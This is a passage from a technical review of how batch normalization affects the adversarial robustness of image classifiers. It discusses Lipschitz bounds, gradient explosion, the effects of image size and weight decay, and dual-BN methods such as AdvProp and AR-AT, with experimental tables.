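One possible remedy is to cap the gain directly. The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest ratio of the distance between two outputs to the distance between their inputs. For a linear layer, it equals the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen a change to its input. The spectral norm of a BN layer at test time is its largest gain in absolute value. In a plain chain of layers with activation functions that never enlarge a difference, the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound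 on the network's Lipschitz constant.

The dissertation *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) is mainly about removing the influence of chosen training data. It presents FastClip, a method that caps spectral norms layer by layer, and also considers how to clip BN layers. Capping only the convolutions could achieve very little, because BN cancels the scale of the weights that feed it. If the cap halves those weights, the gain of the next BN layer doubles.

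According to Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, a lower Lipschitz constant makes a single model more robust but also makes adversarial examples transfer more easily from one model to another. In experiments by Benz and colleagues, BN-free networks, which have steadier gradients, produced more transferable examples than networks with BN. The Lipschitz result gives some support to smoothness as the explanation.

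### Gradient explosion with depth

A deep network stacks many of these layers, and their effects can compound. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) calculates how this happens in untrained, fully connected networks with random weights, in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In this limit the inputs to each layer's units follow a Gaussian distribution, so the calculation only has to track how similar the examples in a batch are to each other from one layer to the next. With most common activation functions, the batch settles into a state in which every pair of examples is equally similar. A second calculation, which runs backwards from the output, then gives the size of the gradient at each layer. It treats the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, a standard simplification.

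Yang and colleagues proved that, once the batch has settled, the squared length of the gradient grows by a constant factor above 1 with every layer on the way back from the output. This holds for any activation function that leads to the settled state. For ReLU, the common function that replaces negative values with zero, the factor falls toward

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi-1}\approx 1.467$$

as the batch gets larger. The length itself therefore grows by about 1.21 per layer, which comes to 46 times over 20 layers and roughly 14,000 times over 50. Without any activation function, the factor is $(B-2)/(B-3)$ for a batch of $B$ examples. At $B = 32$ this is 30/29, and the gradient grows only 2.3 times over 50 layers.

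In a network without BN, one can prevent this growth by choosing the variance of the random weights. With BN, this choice has no effect because the layer cancels the scale of the weights. Raising $c$ reduces the growth but does not stop it. At least for networks at initialization, the result contradicts Ioffe and Szegedy's conjecture that BN might keep each layer from stretching or shrinking gradients much.

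Something similar happens in the forward direction. Yang and colleagues passed two batches of 64 points, differing in a single point, through a deep linear network with BN. The network's representations of the two batches grew less alike with depth. Galloway and colleagues ran a version with two classes, with the points of one class on a circle inside the other's. By the fourteenth layer, the network with BN had mixed the classes together, while a linear network without BN kept them apart at any depth. They base their argument that BN discards information about distances on this result.

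Galloway and colleagues call their robustness results consistent with the theory of gradient explosion, but the theory fits those results poorly, though it agrees well with their results on trainability. When they trained fully connected networks on MNIST, the greatest depth at which training worked rose with the batch size and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that gradients grow more slowly in larger batches, so larger batches should do less harm to robustness. In the same experiment, however, robustness fell as the batch size rose, at least among networks of about 25 layers or fewer. Batch size wasn't the only thing that changed, because the learning rate rose in proportion to it while the number of epochs stayed fixed. They also found that one BN layer was enough to make a small network very fragile, even though such a network has no stack of BN layers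 in which gradients could explode.

The theory also describes networks before training. Yang and colleagues report that gradients become far more even across the layers after a single step of gradient descent. Their networks have no skip connections, the shortcuts around blocks of layers that make a ResNet trainable at great depth. Gradient explosion is a proven property of deep, untrained BN networks, but it seems an unlikely main cause of the gaps in the paired comparisons, most of which used trained networks of 8 to 19 layers.

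### Two nearly identical batches driven apart

According to Soleymani and colleagues, *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (2023) established that gradients in linear networks need not explode if the input batch satisfies certain full-rank conditions. Roughly, a batch has full rank if no example in it is a weighted sum of the others. Soleymani and colleagues found that a batch that only just meets this requirement can be extremely sensitive to small changes.

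Their network takes a whole batch as its input, written as a matrix $X$ with one row per example and one column per channel. In the main theorem, the batch has $k$ examples and $k$ channels. Each layer multiplies $X$ by an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect but never lengthen anything, and then divides each column by its own length. For simplicity, the layer does not subtract the mean and there is no activation function. Writing $F_m$ for a network of $m$ such layers, the Lipschitz constant is

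$$\mathrm{Lip}(F_m)=\sup_{X\ne Y}\frac{\|F_m(X)-F_m(Y)\|_F}{\|X-Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The theorem states that for every depth $m$ there are orthogonal weights for which

$$\mathrm{Lip}(F_m)\ge C\,e^{\kappa m},$$

with positive constants $C$ and $\kappa$ that do not depend on the depth. Since the weights can't enlarge anything, the growth must come from the normalization.

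This can happen in a batch of two examples with two channels. The first example has activations (0.6, 0.6) and the second has (0.8, 0.8). The second channel is a copy of the first, so the batch is rank-deficient. Changing the examples to (0.608, 0.592) and (0.794, 0.806), a total change of length 0.014, gives the batch full rank.

Suppose the layer's weights form the sum and the difference of the two channels, each divided by √2. The sum channel is the same for both batches and normalizes to 0.6 and 0.8. The difference channel is zero for the original batch and stays zero after normalization, since a small $c$ prevents division by zero. For the altered batch, the difference channel holds 0.0113 and −0.0085, and dividing by its length of about 0.014 gives 0.8 and −0.6. The outputs are therefore 1 apart, about 70 times the distance between the two input batches.

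The general proof repeats this over many layers. It measures how evenly the columns of a batch spread in different directions:

$$I(X)=\frac{\det(X^\top X)^{1/k}}{\mathrm{tr}(X^\top X)/k}.$$

$I$ is 0 for a rank-deficient batch and 1 when the columns are perpendicular and equally long. In the example, it is 0 for the original batch, 0.02 for the altered batch, and 1 for the layer's output on the altered batch. An inequality from *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* shows that applying a random orthogonal matrix and then normalizing raises $I$ on average. At least one matrix must therefore do as well as the average, and Soleymani and colleagues pick such a matrix for each layer. As long as $I$ is below a chosen level, every layer multiplies it by at least a fixed factor above 1.

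After $m$ layers the full-rank batch has well-spread columns, even if it started exponentially close to a rank-deficient one. The rank-deficient batch remains rank-deficient, because neither multiplying by a matrix nor rescaling columns can raise the rank. A matrix with well-spread columns is at least a certain distance from every rank-deficient matrix, so the final distance between the two batches cannot fall below that minimum. The starting distance, however, can shrink exponentially as the depth grows. The ratio of the final distance to the starting distance is the exponential in the theorem.

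To turn this into a wrong classification, Soleymani and colleagues add a linear classifier to the output and place its boundary halfway between the two final results. The network then classifies the original batch with a comfortable margin, but an exponentially small perturbation changes the predicted class. They also extend the theorem to layers that subtract the mean and to networks with ReLU. The ReLU version sets the learned shift to 2, which keeps every activation positive, so ReLU has no effect and the network behaves like the linear one. The proof therefore doesn't cover ReLU networks in ordinary use.

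### How far the theorem applies

The theorem concerns the worst case over both inputs and weights. Soleymani and colleagues checked numerically how typical that case is, using two channels and weights chosen to raise $I$ as much as possible at each layer. The distance between their constructed pairs grew exponentially with depth, as predicted. For input pairs differing by random Gaussian noise, the median and 95th percentile of the ratio stayed nearly flat. Flat results for random pairs don't rule out adversarial examples, since an attacker searches for the worst perturbation. But an attacker can't choose the weights, and the theorem doesn't show that training produces weights like those in the construction.

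A larger difficulty is that the network in the theorem normalizes with the statistics of the batch it is processing. The proof doesn't apply to a deployed classifier, which uses running statistics, because these make each BN layer a fixed multiplication and addition. Without activation functions, the whole network is then a fixed affine map applied to each image separately, and it enlarges a given perturbation by the same amount whatever the rank of the batch.

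A related weakness can remain, though. If the running statistics in the example came from batches like the original one, the stored spread of the difference channel would be zero. Its gain would then be as high as $c$ allows, and any perturbation that reached the channel would be greatly enlarged. As with the two neighbouring pixels, BN amplifies directions in which the training data barely vary. Finding out how many such channels a trained network has, and whether later layers use them, requires measurement.

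Soleymani and colleagues ran the noise experiments to provide some evidence of this kind. They first observed that images are close to low rank when treated as matrices of pixels. In CIFAR-10, most of an image's energy lies in the first few of its 32 singular components, the patterns whose weighted sum makes up the image. They then added the four kinds of noise from their MNIST tests to images given to a pretrained ResNet56 with BN. Noise that altered only the strength of patterns already in the image did much less damage than pixel noise or row and column shifts of the same energy.

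This matches their prediction, but the link to the theorem has several problems. The theorem's matrix has a row for each example in a batch, whereas the experiment's matrix is a single image. BN in a convolutional network averages over positions as well as images, so patches of one image might take the place of examples, but this is only an analogy. The row and column shifts also often left an image's effective rank unchanged or even lowered it, yet they were still much more harmful than noise within the existing patterns. An increase in effective rank therefore can't explain all the damage. A shift can add a new direction without making the image more complex overall, so the damage may depend on whether the noise falls outside the original patterns.

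The experiments did not include a ResNet56 without BN for comparison. Any classifier, normalized or not, might more easily tolerate changes in the strength of existing patterns. The only BN-free controls were the small networks in the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST tests. All the noise was also random, while the theorem is about worst-case perturbations. Soleymani and colleagues describe their theory as a partial explanation of why BN affects robustness, and the evidence so far does not support a stronger claim.

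### Image size and weight decay

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, traced vulnerability to a different source, the number of pixels. For a small epsilon the loss is nearly linear in the pixels, and the best attack raises it by about

$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

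where $d$ is the number of pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted from a weighted sum that the damage grows in proportion to $d$. But the usual way of initializing a network gives smaller weights to units with more inputs, so that the signal keeps its scale from layer to layer. The typical weight then has a size of about $1/\sqrt d$, and adding up $d$ of them gives $\sqrt d$. Doubling the width and height of an image quadruples $d$, so it should double the damage.

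Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for ReLU networks of almost any architecture at initialization, without assuming BN. To test whether it also holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks at each size. The sum of the gradients still grew with $\sqrt d$, and vulnerability grew with it, but clean accuracy was the same at every size. Adversarial training with PGD weakened this dependence and, when strong enough, removed it.

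Galloway and colleagues objected that BN was a confounder in these experiments. At least some of the networks had a BN layer after every convolution, so BN might explain why a result about untrained networks still held after training. They therefore enlarged MNIST digits from 28 pixels a side to 56 and 84, and trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers, with and without a single BN layer. They attacked the networks with 100 steps of iterated FGSM, setting epsilon to one tenth of the standard deviation of the pixel values. They also tried weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Each cell in the table gives accuracy without BN, then with BN.

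| Image width | Weight decay | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | no | 98.0 / 97.9 | 66.7 / 22.9 |
| 56 | no | 98.2 / 98.2 | 53.2 / 8.6 |
| 84 | no | 98.3 / 98.3 | 47.6 / 6.1 |
| 56 | yes | 97.6 / 96.2 | 87.9 / 66.2 |
| 84 | yes | 97.0 / 93.3 | 87.9 / 65.1 |

Without weight decay, networks are more vulnerable on larger images whether or not they have BN. When image size grows from 28 to 84 pixels, accuracy under attack falls by 19 percentage points without BN and 17 with it. The BN network starts from a lower accuracy, so its proportional loss is much larger, at 73% compared with 29%. BN therefore can't be the source of the dependence on image size, though it may make that dependence steeper.

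With weight decay, the dependence on image size almost disappears between 56 and 84 pixels in both networks, but the one with BN remains about 22 points less accurate under attack. Image size and BN therefore appear to be separate problems. The comparison is imperfect because Galloway and colleagues used a stronger penalty for the larger images and report no result with weight decay at 28 pixels. At 84 pixels, the penalty also reduced the BN network's clean accuracy by 5 points.

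They conclude that vulnerability has no inherent relationship with input dimension. This conflicts less than it seems to with the work of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, whose proof assumes standard random weights and who also found that strong enough regularization removes the effect after training. Both groups enlarged images by copying pixels, which adds no information, so a network could in principle average the copies and be exactly as robust as on the originals. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also shrank real photographs of 256 by 256 pixels to smaller sizes and found essentially the same dependence on dimension. The test of weight decay used only enlarged digits.

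The reason Galloway and colleagues give for the benefit of weight decay has to do with margins, the distances between images and the boundary separating the classes. A linear classifier with weights $w$ and bias $b$ gives an image the score $w\cdot x+b$, which equals $\|w\|\,d(x)$, where $d(x)$ is the signed distance from the image to the boundary. With labels $y$ of 1 and −1, the training loss is

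$$\log\!\left(1+e^{-\|w\|\,y\,d(x)}\right).$$

If $\|w\| = 10$, an image on the correct side of the boundary at a distance of 0.5 has a loss of only 0.007, and moving the boundary further away would barely reduce it. If $\|w\| = 1$, the loss is 0.47, and training continues to widen the margin. Weight decay keeps $\|w\|$ small, so images that are correctly classified but close to the boundary still affect training.

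BN interferes with this mechanism because the penalty can't soften the loss through weights whose scale a BN layer cancels. It still can through layers with no BN after them, usually including the last layer, so Galloway and colleagues expect the mechanism to persist in BN networks, but to a lesser degree. It was still strong in their small network with one BN layer. At 56 pixels, weight decay raised that network's accuracy under attack from 8.6% to 66.2%. In a deep network with BN after every convolution, the penalty could soften the loss through far fewer of the weights.

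## Clean and adversarial images in one training batch

In mixed adversarial training, clean and adversarial images share BN's mean and variance, and Xie and Yuille hold that this weakens the resulting robustness.

### One mean and variance for two groups

Suppose that the clean activations in a channel have mean 0 and variance 1, that the adversarial ones have mean 1 and variance 4, and that the batch holds equal numbers of both. The shared mean is 0.5. The shared variance is the average of the two variances plus the variance between the two means:

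$$\frac{1+4}{2}+\frac{(0-0.5)^2+(1-0.5)^2}{2}=2.5+0.25=2.75.$$

BN subtracts 0.5 and divides by the square root of 2.75, about 1.66. The clean activations then have mean −0.30 and variance 0.36, and the adversarial ones have mean 0.30 and variance 1.45. The full batch has mean 0 and variance 1, but neither group does. The learned scale and shift can't correct this because they are the same for both groups.

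With separate statistics, BN would leave the clean activations unchanged and turn an adversarial activation $x$ into $(x-1)/2$, so both groups would have mean 0 and variance 1.

This arithmetic doesn't show that sharing does any harm, because every batch is a mixture. Images of cats and trucks also have different mean activations in many channels, and BN works well on batches that contain both. Experiments are needed to determine whether mixing clean and adversarial images is worse.

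### The ImageNet experiment

Xie and Yuille trained a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet with an epsilon of 16, twice the usual limit. They used targeted PGD attacks, which alter each image to make the network predict a class chosen at random from the 1,000. This is harder than causing just any mistake, so the accuracies below look high for such a large epsilon and aren't comparable with results from untargeted attacks. The training attack took 30 steps and the strongest test attack took 2,000.

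| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and adversarial images, shared BN | 78.0 | 56.2 | 35.6 | 20.9 |
| Adversarial images only, BN | 62.3 | 52.5 | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| Clean and adversarial images, dual BN (adversarial branch) | 64.4 | 51.8 | 40.9 | 38.3 |
| Clean and adversarial images, GN | 67.5 | 52.1 | 41.9 | 39.0 |

Dropping the clean images from training raised robust accuracy from 20.9% to 39.2%. Keeping them but using separate BN branches for clean and adversarial images raised it almost as much, as did replacing BN with group normalization (GN), which computes its statistics within each image.

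The network with shared BN has the highest accuracy of the four under ten steps of PGD and by far the lowest under 2,000. Its accuracy falls by 35 points between those two attacks, while the others lose about 13. Between 500 and 2,000 steps it still fell from 26.6% to 20.9%, while the others changed by no more than half a point. Much of its apparent robustness therefore came from slowing the attack down, and its true robust accuracy is probably below 20.9%.

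Xie and Yuille explain the results with a two-domain hypothesis: clean and adversarial images come from two different distributions, and a network with shared BN fails to learn one representation that suits both. They cite earlier findings that adversarial images produce noisier activations and that a classifier can learn to tell them from clean ones. They also compared the running statistics of the two branches in their dual BN network. In 20 randomly chosen channels of one block, the statistics differed markedly, with larger means and variances in the adversarial branch. The branches share all their convolutional filters, so the filters can't account for the difference. But each branch also learns its own scale and shift, and later experiments cast doubt on whether the benefit comes from the separate statistics.

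The problem does not appear in every setting. Xie and Yuille found that at an epsilon of 8, networks with ordinary BN trained on the mixture could withstand strong attacks, and they cite other groups who had found the same on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They suggest that smaller changes and simpler images leave a gap between the two domains that is small enough for a network to bridge. Most research on adversarial robustness uses these settings, so the 18-point loss comes from a more demanding case than most studies examine.

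### Other explanations for the gap

Removing the clean images changes both the batch statistics and the goal of training, since the network no longer has to do well on clean images. Comparing the dual BN and GN networks with the shared BN network is a better test, because all three train on the same images with the same loss weights.

Even so, the networks balance clean and robust accuracy differently. The network with shared BN classifies 78.0% of clean images correctly, close to the 78.9% with standard training, while the three robust networks reach only 62% to 68%. Some of their robustness could come from giving up clean accuracy, independently of the BN statistics.

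Xie and Yuille also trained networks with shared BN on all the adversarial images but only some of the clean ones, which allows a rough comparison at equal clean accuracy. With 20% of the clean images, the network reached 68.0% clean accuracy and 32.1% accuracy under a 2,000-step attack. GN had nearly the same clean accuracy, 67.5%, and was about 7 points more robust. Dual BN gained only about 1.7 points. Its robust accuracy was 38.3%, compared with about 36.6% for shared BN at the same clean accuracy of 64.4%, estimated by linear interpolation between the networks trained with 20% and 0% of the clean images. The GN result is therefore stronger evidence against shared BN than the dual BN result. However, Xie and Yuille did not train a GN network on adversarial images alone, so GN may simply suit adversarial training better, whether or not clean images are mixed in.

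The other networks in that series don't follow a smooth trend. Robust accuracy was 20.3% with 80% of the clean images, 15.3% with 60% and 29.1% with 40%. The network trained with 60% of the clean images was less robust than the one trained with all of them, which is hard to explain by the share of clean images in the batch. The paper gives one result per setting, so chance may have played a part.

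The strength of the training attack matters even more. The table gives accuracy under 2,000-step PGD for networks trained against weaker attacks.

| PGD steps in training | Adversarial images only, BN | Mixed, shared BN | Mixed, dual BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39.2 | 20.9 | 38.3 |
| 20 | 38.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| 10 | 36.8 | 3.2 | 32.8 |
| 5 | 35.9 | 0.0 | 31.2 |

With a five-step training attack, mixed training with shared BN gave no robustness, while the other two methods kept most of theirs. Increasing the attack to 30 steps narrowed the gap between shared and dual BN from 31 points to 17. The shared network's accuracy was still rising at 30 steps, so a stronger training attack might have narrowed the gap further.

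A possible reason is that the network learns to defeat the particular attack used in training. The network trained against five steps kept 41.5% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD, 17.6% under 20 and 0.2% under 100. A network can lower its adversarial loss by making a short attack fail, without becoming hard to fool, and still keep the non-robust features that give it high clean accuracy. Shared BN seems to make this shortcut easier to find, but the experiment doesn't show how. A mismatch of means and variances is one possible explanation. Xie and Yuille did not report results for GN networks trained against weaker attacks, which would have helped separate the effect of mixing clean and adversarial images from BN's other effects.

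Adversarial logit pairing, which penalizes differences between the network's output scores for a clean image and its adversarial version, shows the same sensitivity. With shared BN, it reached 23.0% with 30 training steps, only slightly more than plain mixed training, and fell to 3.3% with ten. Dual BN raised the 30-step result to 35.3%. The penalty therefore did little to solve the problem while clean and adversarial images shared BN layers.

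### How dual BN works

Dual BN comes from Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, who wanted to raise clean accuracy, not robustness. They named their training method AdvProp. The main BN layers handle clean images and a set of auxiliary BN layers handles adversarial ones. One training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean images.
2. Attack them with PGD, running the network with its auxiliary BN layers.
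3. Pass the clean batch through the network with the main BN layers and compute the loss.
4. Pass the adversarial batch through the network with the auxiliary BN layers and compute the loss.
5. Add the two losses and update the weights.

Both losses change the convolutional filters, but only the clean loss changes the scale and shift of the main BN layers, and only the adversarial loss changes those of the auxiliary ones. The main and auxiliary layers also keep separate running statistics. The auxiliary layers take little memory because BN has few parameters, and they add only 0.5% to the parameter count of the largest network in the paper's main comparison.

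Programmers later adapted Yang's *Training script for ImageNet* (2017) to this method. The adapted code joins $N$ clean images and their $N$ adversarial versions into one batch of $2N$. At every BN layer, it splits the batch in half, sends the clean half through the main BN and the adversarial half through the auxiliary BN, and rejoins the results.

### Adversarial images as a way to raise clean accuracy

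Before AdvProp, researchers had generally found that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues compared standard training, mixed training with shared BN, and AdvProp, on ResNets and EfficientNets, a family of networks numbered B0 to B7 by size. The table gives clean accuracy, with a training epsilon of 4.

| Network | Standard training | Mixed, shared BN | AdvProp |
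|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 73.5 | 77.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0 | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3 | 77.9 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.2 |

On the ResNets, mixed training with shared BN lowers clean accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points compared with standard training, while AdvProp raises it by 0.4 to 0.8. On EfficientNet-B7, mixed training helps even with shared BN, and the auxiliary layers add only 0.1 point. On the small EfficientNet-B0, AdvProp falls just short of standard training at this epsilon and beats it only with a weaker attack, reaching 77.6% at an epsilon of 1. Xie and colleagues' headline figures use the best of four attack strengths for each network, chosen on the same images used to report accuracy, which slightly inflates AdvProp's results. With AdvProp, the larger EfficientNet-B8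 rose from 84.8% to 85.5%, the best result on ImageNet without extra training data at the time.

AdvProp's separate BN branches barely raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy on ordinary clean images compared with shared BN, but they helped more on difficult test sets. Mean error on corrupted images, measured relative to a reference network, fell from 59.4% with standard training to 56.0% with mixed training and shared BN, and to 52.9% with AdvProp. On ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs that are hard for classifiers, accuracy rose from 37.7% with standard training to 40.4% with shared BN and 44.7% with AdvProp.

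To measure the gap between the two domains, Xie and colleagues ran clean test images through each branch of the trained networks. The main branch scored 3.4 points higher on EfficientNet-B0 and 1.9 points higher on EfficientNet-B7. They conclude that larger networks are better at finding a representation that suits both clean and adversarial images, and so depend less on separate BN layers. They also note that earlier studies had used an epsilon of 16, which pushes adversarial images further from clean ones. Size isn't the only factor, since mixed training with shared BN still lowered the accuracy of ResNet-200. They leave the role of architecture open.

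AdvProp says nothing about resistance to attack. It discards the auxiliary layers after training, and the paper reports no accuracy under adversarial attack.

### Choosing a branch at test time

Dual BN produces two classifiers that share one set of filters. In Xie and Yuille's experiment, the clean branch classified 79.3% of clean images correctly. The adversarial branch kept 38.3% accuracy under attack but classified only 64.4% of clean images correctly. To get both the 79.3% and the 38.3%, the user would need to know which images an attacker had altered, to choose the right branch for each image. A detector could try to identify the altered images, but an attacker who knew about the detector could try to fool it as well.

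Dual BN offers little if the user sends every image through the adversarial branch. With that branch, Xie and Yuille's network had 2.1 points higher clean accuracy and 0.9 points lower robust accuracy than a network trained on adversarial images alone.

A compromise is to use both branches and average their output scores. If $z_c$ are the scores from the clean branch, $z_a$ those from the adversarial branch and $w$ a weight between 0 and 1, the final scores are

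$$z=(1-w)\,z_c+w\,z_a .$$

Suppose the clean branch gives "cat" a score of 4 and "dog" a score of 1, while the adversarial branch gives them 1 and 2. If the adversarial branch has weight $w=0.5$, the weighted averages are 2.5 and 1.5, and the prediction is "cat". At $w=0.9$ they are 1.3 and 1.9, and the prediction is "dog". Every image needs two passes through the network, which roughly doubles the computation per prediction.

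Wang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with ResNet26 at an epsilon of 8, using AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD. At $w=0$, where only the clean branch counts, the network had 69.7% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Raising $w$ to 0.9 lowered clean accuracy to 57.1% and raised robust accuracy to 6.3%. They also tried averaging the two branches' outputs inside the BN layers, either in all of them or in a random selection, but found that averaging the final scores gave the best balance.

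### Keeping only the adversarial branch

If the adversarial branch is accurate enough on clean images to be used alone, there is no need to choose between branches. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) pursue this in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* with AR-AT, a method that uses the clean branch only during training, to provide targets for the adversarial branch.

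Invariance regularization means adding a penalty when a network represents an image and its adversarial version differently. Let $f_a$ and $f_c$ be the network with its adversarial and clean BN branches, and let $r_a$ and $r_c$ be the internal representations that they compute for the adversarial image $x^{*}$ and the clean image $x$. In simplified form, the loss is

$$a\,L\big(f_a(x^{*}),y\big)+b\,L\big(f_c(x),y\big)+k\,D\big(h(r_a),\,r_c\big),$$

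where $a$, $b$ and $k$ are weights, $D$ is a distance based on the angle between two vectors, and $h$ is a small extra network that predicts the clean representation from the adversarial one. The last term treats $r_c$ as a fixed target. It therefore pulls the adversarial representation toward the clean one and never the reverse. Waseda and colleagues found that without this restriction the penalty often pushed the weights in the opposite direction from the classification loss.

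To see what the separate BN layers contribute, they started from a plain version of the loss without $h$ and added the separate layers and the fixed target, alone and together. Each cell gives clean accuracy, followed by accuracy under AutoAttack at an epsilon of 8.

| Network and data | Shared BN | Split BN | Shared BN, fixed target | Split BN, fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.93 / 46.50 | 84.35 / 47.96 | 82.47 / 45.21 | 85.51 / 49.30 |
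| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 86.25 / 41.17 | 87.13 / 47.31 | 86.60 / 42.04 | 88.27 / 47.98 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 60.23 / 19.66 | 62.41 / 22.45 | 61.55 / 20.15 | 67.04 / 22.25 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 61.70 / 20.72 | 62.72 / 24.32 | 61.82 / 19.76 | 67.87 / 24.46 |

CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but with a hundred classes. In all eight comparisons, splitting BN raised both accuracies, by 0.9 to 6.1 points on clean images and by 1.5 to 6.1 under attack. The ablation results don't include the spread between runs, but the full method's robust accuracy had a standard deviation of only about half a point over five runs, so most of these gains are too large to be chance.

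This is better evidence for separate branches than the ImageNet results. Clean and robust accuracy rise together in a single classifier, so the gain can't come from trading one for the other, and AutoAttack is less likely than PGD to overestimate robustness. The gains also appear on small images at an epsilon of 8, where Xie and Yuille expected shared BN to cause little trouble, so mixed batches may do some harm there even if robustness doesn't collapse.

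With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the full method reached 87.8% clean accuracy and 49.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.8% and 42.4% for purely adversarial training. Each training step took 15% longer. The clean branch remains vulnerable to attack, even though it shares every filter with the adversarial branch. When Waseda and colleagues used the clean branch at test time instead of the adversarial one, clean accuracy rose from 87.9% to 92.8%, but accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 52.1% to 2.0%.

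They attribute the benefit of split BN to steadier statistics. With shared BN, the running means kept fluctuating from epoch to epoch. With split BN, the clean means were consistently steadier than the shared ones, and the adversarial means were at least as steady. Splitting therefore changes the statistics in the expected direction, but the steadier statistics may not explain the higher accuracy, because the split also gives each group its own scale and shift.

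The benefit also depends on the loss. Waseda and colleagues applied the same changes to TRADES, a widely used method that compares output scores instead of internal representations. With a fixed target, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 85.6% clean accuracy and 48.6% accuracy under AutoAttack using split BN, compared with 80.9% and 49.9% using shared BN. Split BN improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness, so shared BN was not what limited the robustness of TRADES.

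### Do common losses really mix the batch?

A loss can use clean and adversarial images without ever putting them in the same batch. TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, minimizes

$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+b\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x^{*})\big).$$

The KL term measures how far the predicted probabilities for the adversarial image are from those for the clean one, so every update needs the network's output for both images. Its weight $b$ usually lies between 1 and 10. A programmer can join the clean and adversarial images into one batch, as the adapted AdvProp script does, or run the network once for each group. This choice changes the batch statistics but not the formula.

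According to the guide to Zhang and colleagues' official code, users should replace the ordinary loss with a function that takes the network and the clean images, but the guide doesn't specify how that function feeds images to BN. In the PyTorch forum thread *Different behavior of auto grad on PyTorch1.0 and >=1.1*, a user's attack code maximizes a TRADES-style KL term by running the network on the adversarial and clean images in two separate calls. This is one user's attack routine, so it doesn't establish how the official training loss works, but it shows that code of this type need not combine clean and adversarial images in one batch.

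If the training loss also uses separate calls, BN normalizes each group with its own batch statistics, so the shared mean of 0.5 and variance of 2.75 from the worked example never arise. Both calls still update the same running statistics, which therefore mix the two groups. In the example, these would settle near a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 2.5, the average of 1 and 4. This variance is lower than 2.75 because averaging the two variances leaves out the distance between the two means. At test time, normalized clean activations would then have a mean of about −0.32 and a variance of 0.4, instead of the mean of 0 and variance of 1 they had throughout training.

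## Experiments that isolate the parts of the layer

Dual BN separates both the statistics and the learned scale and shift. Xie and Yuille credit the separate statistics, but their experiments always change both parts together. Later experiments change one part at a time, and some algebra helps to interpret their results.

### Absorbing the statistics into the scale and shift

At test time BN works with fixed numbers. Write $s$ for $\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}$, and suppose that the adversarial branch uses the mean $\mu_1$, the spread $s_1$, the scale $\gamma_1$ and the shift $\beta_1$. If we replace its statistics with any other pair, $\mu_2$ and $s_2$, a new scale and shift restore the old output exactly:

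$$\gamma_1\frac{x-\mu_1}{s_1}+\beta_1=\gamma'\,\frac{x-\mu_2}{s_2}+\beta',\qquad \gamma'=\gamma_1\frac{s_2}{s_1},\qquad \beta'=\beta_1+\gamma_1\frac{\mu_2-\mu_1}{s_1}.$$

In the earlier example, the adversarial activations had mean 1 and variance 4, and the mixture had mean 0.5 and variance 2.75. With a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, the adversarial branch turns an activation of 3 into (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Normalizing the same activation with the mixture's statistics gives (3 − 0.5)/1.66 = 1.51. The formula gives a new scale of 0.83 and a new shift of −0.25, so the output is again 0.83 × 1.51 − 0.25 = 1.

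The replacement doesn't change the layer's output for any input, so the next layer receives the same input as before, and the replacement can be repeated layer by layer through the whole network. The rewritten network has the same predictions and gradients as the original, and therefore the same accuracy under any attack. So if each group has its own scale and shift, separate statistics add nothing to what the network can compute at test time.

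Separate statistics can't fully replace separate scales and shifts, because the data determine the mean and variance, while training can set the scale and shift to whatever lowers the loss. If two branches have separate standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ but share one scale, the ratio of the first branch's gain to the second's must be $s_2/s_1$, whether or not that ratio is useful.

A fixed scale and shift can cancel a difference in statistics only if that difference is also fixed, and during training the statistics change with every batch. Gradients also flow through the batch mean and variance, so when clean and adversarial images share these statistics, changing one adversarial image alters the outputs for the clean images in the same batch.

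Even when the statistics are fixed, their values affect how gradient descent trains the network. The channel's gain is $\gamma/s$, so the gradient with respect to $\gamma$ includes a factor of $1/s$. Converting the change in $\gamma$ into a change in gain divides by $s$ again, so each step changes the gain in proportion to $1/s^2$. For the adversarial group in the example, replacing a variance of 4 with 2.75 makes the gain change about 1.45 times as much per step, other things being equal. Networks with different fixed statistics may therefore learn different functions, even if they can represent the same ones.

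### One set of statistics, two scales and shifts

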